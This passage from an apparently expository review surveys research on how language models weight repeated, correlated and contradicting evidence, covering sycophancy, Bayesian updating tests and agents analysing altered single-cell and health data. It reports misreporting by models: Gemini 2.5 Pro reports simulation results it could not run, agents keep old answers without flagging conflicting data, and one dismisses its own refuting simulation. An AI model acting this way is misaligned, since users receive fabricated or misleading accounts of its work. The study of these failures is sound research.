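Four records also need more headings and labels than one, which could have affected the result. In a stricter test, every prompt had the same total length and six slots with the same headings, and the passages filled either one slot or four. The effect had the same direction in all 16 comparisons and was statistically clear in 12, but it was smaller, ranging from 0.6 to 13.3 points. The extra headings and labels may therefore have caused much of the larger effect in the earlier test.

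Liu and colleagues also used this layout for texts about invented products. Four texts in different genres restated the same advertising brief. Spreading them over four slots instead of one increased support for the product by 9.7 to 27.4 points in three models, but reduced it by 4.4 points in Mistral 7B. The order of the texts could have an even larger effect. When Qwen3-8B received four texts with separate origins, merging them reduced support by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 in the other. These averages poorly predict how a model will respond to a particular prompt.

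The proposed remedy is to group records by origin before giving them to the model. Each origin gets one record, which omits exact duplicates but keeps passages that add information. Keeping only one passage per origin would lose evidence. A 160-word record from one document raised support by 2.9 to 29.8 points more than a single 40-word passage from it.

### When following the majority is right

A majority deserves weight when its members investigated independently. If the second blogger had done so and was as reliable as the first, the odds of 6.25 to 1 would be correct, and a reader should switch to 1934. This argument could justify giving some weight to two different users, but it does not apply to the repetition condition in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt named the same user twice.

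Counting publications is still a poor way to count independent sources. Metales and colleagues point out that journalists' two-source rule counts sources that gathered their information separately. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, their detector linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of these links reflected news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were not in the sample.

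Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters may attend the same press conference and take their own notes, for instance. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count. In their model, a source holds a view that may be wrong and issues three reports, each of which may misstate it. Any one report is correct 65% of the time, so alone it favours its claim by 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1. The value of three agreeing reports depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

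| Correlation between reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Odds in favour of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

The rule "count each source once" is correct only in the last row. Even a moderate correlation removes most, but not all, of the value of the extra reports.

### What newer models do

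Schuster and colleagues tested 13 small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues tested much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using prompts that stated how reliable the reports were and how correlated they were with each other. Those two models both came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases.

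Smaller models were less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, which Schuster and colleagues had also used, gave them the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 respectively. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, and often repeated the prior probability stated in the prompt.

The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were copies, this reduced Haiku's error, measured as the average squared distance from the exact probability, from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, it raised Haiku's error from 0.014 to 0.043. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction, and their error on independent reports rose from almost zero to about 0.044. The instruction therefore helps models that double count copied reports, but it makes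 models that already count correctly less accurate when the reports are independent.

Most users can't give a model the exact correlation between its sources. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words instead, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. These mismatches don't necessarily show poor reasoning, because the prompts no longer contained everything needed to calculate that answer.

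Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used stories in which messengers pass on reports from witnesses. They first repeated a report, then had another speaker pass on the same evidence, and finally gave the second speaker evidence with a separate origin. Each figure is the further change in the model's choices at that step, in percentage points:

| Model | Repeating the report | Adding a speaker with the same evidence | Giving that speaker separate evidence |
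|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |

All four models responded most to separate evidence, as they should. Repetition still shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points. It shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points, but in the opposite direction to separate evidence. The effect of separate evidence also depended on what other information the scenario included. In scenarios that also varied the witnesses' past accuracy and the clarity of the evidence, it changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

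### Finding out who copied whom

The newest models did well when the prompt included the origin of each report, but web pages often lack this information. Liu and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the origins from the text alone if the same text could have arisen in different ways. If two pages give 1931 for the bridge, one may have copied the other, or their writers may have visited the archive separately.

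Software can still catch many copies. Metales and colleagues built a detector that looks for shared runs of words, and it found 92% of lightly edited reprints. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the detector found none of them, so Metales and colleagues added a test for whether a later report mentions any new people, places or organisations.

They then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used a filter to show phi4 only one report from each group of suspected copies. Phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims spread by direct copying, compared with 57% to 67% without the filter. It accepted 14% when a language model had reworded the copies, and 34% when the language model had also added invented details. The filter can't remove false reports from outlets that coordinate without copying one another.

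## Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

Counting a copy as a second witness is one way to give evidence the wrong weight. To measure such errors more generally, researchers need a standard for how far a belief should move. "Belief" here just means the probability a model assigns to something. Suppose a model gives a familiar hypothesis 80% and its only rival 20%, so the odds are 4 to 1. New evidence then favours the rival by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule makes the odds 4 to 9, so the familiar hypothesis should fall to 4/13, or about 31%. A revision can miss this in either direction:

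| What the model does | Odds, familiar to rival | Probability of the familiar hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Gives the evidence half its weight | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Gives the evidence one and a half times its weight | 4 to 27 | 13% |
| Ignores its prior | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The weights apply to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so at half weight a ratio of 9 to 1 counts as 3 to 1. A model that gives the evidence half weight revises in the right direction but still chooses the familiar hypothesis. The last two rows are so close that a single revision could hardly show whether a model gives the evidence too much weight or leaves out its prior.

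### Comparing a model with itself

Nobody knows exactly what probability a model ought to give to a sentence of ordinary conversation. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid this problem by comparing a model's updates with its own probabilities. In one of their examples, a speaker discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the model gives some probability to "William Shakespeare" and some to "Jane Austen". The ratio of the two is the prior odds. To get the likelihoods, the researchers put one author's name in the text and read off the probability of the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" coming next. To get the posterior, they put that sentence before the author's name. From these probabilities, each a product over tokens, they calculate

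expected update = log [ P(evidence | Shakespeare) ÷ P(evidence | Austen) ]

observed update = log (posterior odds) − log (prior odds)

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected updates, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should would still score a perfect 1. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, which should also be 1.

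| Model | Parameters | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Across five families of models, BCC correlated strongly (0.91) with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but they measured the size of the errors, which a correlation leaves out. All the models Imran and colleagues tested were small by current standards and had only been pretrained.

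Every slope was well below 1. With a slope of 0.48, the familiar hypothesis in the opening example would fall only to 58%. Imran and colleagues do not know the cause, but slopes were lower when the evidence sentence was improbable. Random noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the line. If noise caused all the scatter in the largest Qwen model's results, the true slope would be about 0.87, so the models may underreact less than they appear to in the table.

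BCC does not test the prior, because the observed update subtracts the prior odds. A model can therefore score 1 with any prior, even one taken entirely from textual frequency. Frequency matching alone can also produce coherence. In a corpus of 1,000 speakers, for example, 800 might name Shakespeare and 200 Austen. If 5% of the first group (40 speakers) and 45% of the second (90 speakers) say they prefer social observers, then 31% of the 130 who say so name Shakespeare, as Bayes' rule requires. A model that had learned only these proportions would be perfectly coherent, provided the order of the two sentences made no difference. Larger models may therefore score higher only because they match the text better.

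### Overshooting with coins

A task with a known answer can show whether updates are the right size. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each. The coin's chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal predicted chance of heads is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2), so after 15 heads in 20 flips it is 16/22, or 73%.

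The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the larger models weren't reliably closer to Bayes' rule, because their predictions often went nearly to 0 or 100%, while the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. Part of the overshoot may come from prompts that ask the model to "predict the next flip". Someone who has to call the next flip of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time should call heads every time, and a model trained to give its best answer may do the same.

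In another task, the larger models were better at working out which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of ratings, but they did not reliably use this to predict how the viewer would rate one more film.

### Bets a model is sure to lose

A forecaster's probabilities can be inconsistent before any evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first outcome happens, and 50 cents for the same bet on the second. Buying both costs $1.10 and returns $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the forecaster's probabilities break the rules of probability theory.

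Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B to 30 forecasting problems. They tested three rules, all of which Gemini broke when it answered each question in a separate chat:

| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
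| A narrower event is no more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

Across separate chats, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one problem in 30 for Gemma. A model that has its first answer in the chat only has to subtract it from 100%, so the improvement shows that it can apply the rules, not that it has a stable estimate. The rates across separate chats may exaggerate the problem, because the models answered with some randomness and the researchers counted any difference, however small,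 as a violation.

Violations of the third rule are the most relevant to textual frequency, because they show that a probability can depend on wording. Filbry and colleagues did not measure how common the wordings were, so familiarity is only one possible reason for the violations. Inconsistent answers may still be sincere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that violate the rules of probability.

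### Working out a posterior from stated numbers

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in an invented world, ProteinWorld, where a model must identify a protein from the results of experiments. For each protein, the prompt gives the prior probability and the distribution of each property. The names and numbers are made up, so no protein is more familiar than another.

In one example, four proteins were equally likely before a measurement of −1.47. That value was 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two, so the correct posterior is 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36%. It ranked the two proteins correctly, but those percentages correspond to evidence of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer.

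The full tests, which used ProteinWorld and the game 20 Questions, showed the same pattern. In 20 Questions, a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Without reasoning, all five models tested updated poorly in both tasks. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in ProteinWorld, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

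A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so a model has to estimate them by simulation. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognised this but had no way to run code. It reported simulation results anyway:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and Python | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
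| Luminase | 4.3% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it approximated the answer by hand and gave both Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could raise either probability above zero.

These tests, like Shao and colleagues' reports with stated reliability, show that recent models can calculate a posterior when the prompt contains everything they need. But the researchers also fixed the prior. They stated it in ProteinWorld, and in 20 Questions they scored the models as if all the candidate animals were equally likely at the start. A model could do well on both tests and still start from whatever appears most often in its training text when it isn't given a prior.

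### Beliefs a model does not state

A model's stated probabilities may differ from the information it has when it acts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game: simple two-choice games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, where players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

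The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict hidden facts such as the opponent's type from a model's internal activity just before it moved. They call the probe's estimates internal beliefs. They also asked the model about the same facts. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

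They then calculated BCC for both kinds of belief. In the two-choice games, they based the expected updates on the opponents' actual strategies instead of the model's own likelihoods. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each A then multiplies the odds of the first type by 3, in any round. Three As in a row raise its probability from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The probability rises less each time, but the log-odds, which BCC uses, rise by the same amount.

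In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones, but both followed it less closely as the games went on. The BCC of internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-choice games, and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. In Llama's two-choice games, the slope began near 1 and later fell below it, so its internal beliefs increasingly underreacted to new moves.

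Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain the decline, since the prompt repeated the full history every time. But the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity and the middle ones the hardest, which may be part of the explanation. A model with this pattern would tend to keep its first impression through a long interaction.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different opponent, play in the two-choice games shifted towards the appropriate strategy in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In about 95% of games, the best move given the internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play. Because this information affects the model's choices so weakly, the term "internal belief" overstates its role.

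### A user's claim as evidence

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else, and many attribute it to training that rewards approval. But a user's opinion is also testimony, which can be a good reason to change one's mind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how much of sycophancy this explains in two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They varied who made the claim, how accurate the source supposedly was (20%, 50% or 90%), whether the answer came from a lookup tool, and who would see the model's reply.

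The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. Credible sources, such as textbooks and experts, influenced them far more than the user did. When a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. The lookup tool's result was especially influential. Most models responded almost as strongly when the user reported that the tool had returned the same answer, so their response depended mainly on the apparent quality of the evidence rather than on how it reached them.

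A Bayesian would also give more weight to more accurate sources, but the right amount depends on facts that the prompts leave out. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 20%. The suggested answer should then rise or fall to these values:

| Stated accuracy of the source | If its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options | If half its errors fall on the suggested option |
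|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 11% |
| 50% | 69% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |

A source that is right half the time may thus provide evidence of 9 to 1, enough to lower the probability of the model's own answer from 80% to 31%, or only 2 to 1, which is too little to overturn that answer. Shapira and colleagues chose wrong options that another model was prone to choose, so the last column may be more realistic. Their results show that the models rank sources sensibly, but not that they give each source the right weight.

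Other results fit the rational reading less well. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person without credentials. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found similar extra deference to the user in judgements about morality, culture and how conversations would end. The study calculated the posterior implied by each model's own prior and likelihoods, and compared it with the model's answer when nobody, a third party or the user gave an opinion. The user's opinion usually increased the error in models that already updated too much. In a model that updates too little, it can bring the answer closer to the correct one by accident. For example, if a model has lowered its probability for an explanation only to 57% when it should be at 31%, a user who favours the rival explanation might push it to 45%.

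Seeking the user's approval does not seem to explain the excess either. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's claim still had about the same effect. This result may not extend beyond factual questions. In Samanta and colleagues' tests with posts about personal conflicts, models favoured the post's writer more when talking with the writer than when only reading the same evidence.

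The size of the updates is the strongest evidence against calling them rational, at least in small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a bare statement such as "I believe the answer is B" raised the log-odds of a wrong answer by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. On a question with four options, an update that large would be appropriate if the user were right about 99% of the time. A source described as reliable raised the log-odds only slightly more, by 6.49.

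To test whether deference to users and updating on other sources share a mechanism, the researchers set to zero 1,000 of this model's billions of weights, selected using only examples of deference to users. On new questions with the same wording, the share of answers that users could overturn fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, while general abilities barely changed. But the model also became harder to correct when its first answer was wrong and a reliable source gave the right one. The average rise in the right answer's log-odds fell from 6.14 to 2.86. Repeating the selection with examples of reliable sources identified about a third of the same weights, whereas repeating it with different examples of deference identified 70% to 85% of them.

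The larger models show a similar trade-off. In a test where the suggested answer was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus seems much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many valid corrections. System prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less responsive to credible sources.

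## Biological data altered to contradict the known answer

The tests of updating gave models the evidence as sentences or stated probabilities. An AI agent that analyses laboratory data has to extract the evidence from files, and it may have seen the published result in training. If it gives that result, the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the files or from training. To distinguish the two, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the files to contradict the published result.

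### Three edits to the same data

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about the conclusions of published single-cell studies. These studies measure the activity of many genes in each of many individual cells. A single statistic computed from the supplied data could decide 22 of the 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the data did not support the benchmark's answer, which left 18 questions from 13 studies.

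For each question, they fixed the deciding statistic in advance and made three edited versions of the files:

| Evidence | What the edit does | What an agent that relies on the data should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Shuffles the cells and genes and renames the donors | Give the same answer |
| Withdrawn | Deletes the gene in question, removes a comparison group or makes the groups equal | Change its answer or report that the data can't decide |
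| Reversed | Swaps the values of two genes, moves a gene's activity to another cell type or removes cells of certain types | Give the answer that the data now support |

Zhang and Li accepted an edit only after recalculating the statistic on every edited file, including the raw counts, and confirming that it behaved as intended. They also had to hide traces of the editing, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. They passed every file, including the originals, through the same program, which also deleted summaries that would still have shown the old evidence. The agents had no web access.

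### One gene question through every version

One question is which gene marker "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1. The answer is the gene with the largest difference when its average activity in all other cells is subtracted from its average activity in endothelial cells.

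In the original data that gene is PECAM1. The withdrawn version has no PECAM1 measurements at all. In the reversed version, PECAM1 and PAX7 have exchanged values in every cell, so PAX7 now looks like the endothelial marker. The agents ran on this question 16 times:

| Agent | Runs | Original or preserved | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data can't decide | PAX7 |
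| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Biomni (a biomedical agent running Sonnet 5) | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

After the deletion, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose it as "the only option left". Under the benchmark's scoring rule, all 16 runs get full marks for this version. For the reversed version, the 11 runs that kept PECAM1 get full marks and the 5 that followed the data get no marks.

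### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To give credit only for answers that respond to the data, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) as the share of runs in which all three of these conditions hold:

1. The agent answers correctly on the original data.
2. When the evidence disappears, the agent changes its answer or states that the data can't support one.
3. When the evidence reverses, the agent gives the newly supported answer.

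In the PECAM1 example, only the three Haiku runs meet all three conditions, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%. These are the results for all 18 questions, with three runs of each model per version:

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
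| Average of the Claude models | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Without data, the agents saw only the question and a short description of the study. Adding the data raised the Claude models' accuracy by just 12 percentage points.

The 41% figure does not mean that the agents ignored the data in the other 59% of runs. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for it but leaves the evidence against the other three genes. An agent that measures those three and finds that none fits has a good reason to choose PECAM1, but it fails the second condition unless it also warns that the data are inconclusive. About one in five correct runs used this process of elimination. The share of runs that followed reversed data is a better measure of whether evidence can overcome what a model already knows. The Claude agents followed the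 reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

The answer format also made it hard to express doubt. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where credit for the old answer fell from 30% to 21%.

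### Hiding the gene names

An agent might miss a reversal because it analyses the data badly or because it already knows the answer. To find out which, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every name with a meaningless identifier such as G21386. They used the same identifiers in the data, question, options and background, and removed database codes that could reveal the genes. The deciding statistic still supported the same option in every version.

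| Measure (named → hidden) | Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% → 27% | 87% → 30% | 87% → 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% → 91% | 100% → 93% | 90% → 83% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% → 93% | 53% → 93% | 53% → 87% |
| EGA | 39% → 69% | 20% → 57% | 23% → 53% |

Without the names, the agents could no longer recall the answers, but they could still work them out from the files. They were able to detect most reversals, but knowing the genes stopped them from using that ability. The models still recognised one question's study from its background. Excluding that question hardly changes the result, with the Claude models' rate of following reversed data rising from 54% to 93% when the names are removed.

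Another comparison seems to show that prior knowledge is not the obstacle, but it is much weaker evidence than hiding the names. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents followed 62% of reversals when they had answered correctly without data and 57% when they had not. If prior knowledge were the obstacle, we would expect the first figure to be lower. But this comparison is between different questions, and some reversals may be harder to detect than others, whereas hiding the names compares each question with itself.

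Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems, for which the agents had little to recall. The Claude agents changed their answers correctly after a reversal in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed about as often (47%). On these problems, inconsistent analysis limited the agents more than prior knowledge did.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who found PAX7 marking endothelial cells would probably suspect an error in the file. Suppose that one file in 1,000 has two gene labels exchanged, and that the chance that PAX7 really is the endothelial marker and PECAM1 is not is one in 100,000. Both possibilities would produce the same data, so the odds favour a labelling error by 100 to 1. The error is also the simpler explanation, because one exchange accounts for the unexpected results for both genes. It would be nearly correct too, since the researchers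 did exchange them. The question also asks which marker "was used", which is PECAM1 regardless of what the file contains.

Sonnet 5 reasoned this way in one run. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, but Zhang and Li had moved its activity to the cone cells in the data. Sonnet found the gene most active in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods.

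Hiding the names also removes any reason to suspect the data, because nobody has expectations about G21386. A rational agent might therefore follow the reversed data more often without them. The rise from 58% to 93% shows that prior knowledge affected the answers, but not that the agents gave it too much weight.

The agents' explanations make this charitable reading less likely. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though an analyst who suspected a labelling error should report it. The runs that kept the old answer did claim less support, with only 13% describing the data as fully supporting it, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. A user would usually learn that the support was incomplete, but not that the data favoured a different answer.

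Zhang and Li add that the agents followed only slightly more reversals (67%) even when the altered result looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. But the Claude agents followed 93% of reversals on five of the seven questions about cell proportions and none on the other two, one of which has a second valid analysis. Apart from those two questions, the agents followed ordinary-looking reversals about as well as they did when gene names were hidden. This suggests that they distrusted implausible data rather than resisting new evidence in general, although seven questions are too few to settle the matter.

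### The same numbers under different labels

A prior can legitimately change the conclusion someone draws from an analysis, but it shouldn't determine which analysis they accept. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving four agents 20,000 synthetic health records and asking whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every run, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". All four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

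In the first set of records, the exposure really did raise the risk. An agent could see this by adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later medical visits and medication, which the exposure may itself affect, the harm shrank or disappeared. In the second set, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the mistaken analysis:

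| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccination | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM favoured the mistaken analysis under whichever label, vaccination or alcohol, it moved the result toward their prior. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. A belief that later medical visits matter more for vaccination than for alcohol would justify different analyses, but it would produce the same difference in both sets of records.

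Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2. When Yang told it to estimate the exposure's total effect and pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure, it found the harm in 46% of vaccination runs, up from 12%. It still found the harm in every alcohol run. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the error in this task but followed only 65% of the reversals in the single-cell data. A model that resists a prior in one task may therefore not do so in another.

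The prior can come from an assigned belief as well as from training. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned agents opposing beliefs, and the agents drew different and often opposite conclusions from the same data in four fields, including biology.

### Known facts and common claims

Zhang and Li's results show the influence of prior knowledge, which is not the same as how often an answer appears in text. PECAM1 probably appears near the words "endothelial cells" in many papers, but that is because it is a good marker. The original data supported the familiar answer to all 18 questions, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that has learned a fact from one that repeats whatever it has read most often. To distinguish them, researchers would need questions whose correct answer is a rarely mentioned gene rather than a much-discussed one.

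*Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* comes closer to measuring frequency. Models ranked candidate genes by how likely they were to cause a disease, and gave higher ranks to genes with more submissions in ClinVar, a public archive of reports on human genetic variants. The number of submissions reflects how much attention a gene has received. But laboratories have good reason to submit more reports on genes that cause more disease, so some of this preference may be justified.

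### Agents that follow new results too readily

The opposite error also occurs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan ten rounds of experiments for tasks such as finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. The experiments' results came from tables of existing measurements. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from the models' written reasoning and choice of experiments.

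Rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The models' beliefs moved predictably away from their earlier values, which means the models gave new results too much weight. The largest swing came after the first round. The pattern was similar whether the prompt used real chemical names, generic labels or unrelated words such as "birch" and "bird", so hiding the names did not have the effect it had on the single-cell questions.

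What the models knew may explain the difference. Akke and colleagues dropped a dataset that the models seemed to have memorised, so in the remaining tasks the models had general expectations about chemistry but apparently did not know the best candidates. Models may hold on to a specific fact but give up a general expectation too easily, though neither study tested this directly. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did keep some preferences despite the data, consistently avoiding the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) that worked best in one reaction.

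Agents can also reject a false prior when the evidence contradicts it. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave five agents partly misleading background information in a simulated discovery task. All five rejected the false part, although one justified its choice of what to measure with physics that its own data contradicted.

### Ignored evidence in 25,000 runs

In these studies, researchers compared an agent's answers across several versions of a task. Another approach is to examine how an agent uses each result during a single run. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in an unknown solution. They divided the written records of some runs into hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements,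 and marked how these were connected.

The agents ignored evidence in 68% of these records and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the spectrum of its proposed compound and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

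These percentages need careful reading. They come from a sample of 626 records, not from all 25,000 runs. And as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, the 68% counts every task in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that overlooked each result with a probability of only 10% would overlook at least one of eleven results 69% of the time. This probably explains an odd pattern in the results for individual models:

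| Model | Revised a hypothesis after refutation | Ignored evidence at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 35% |

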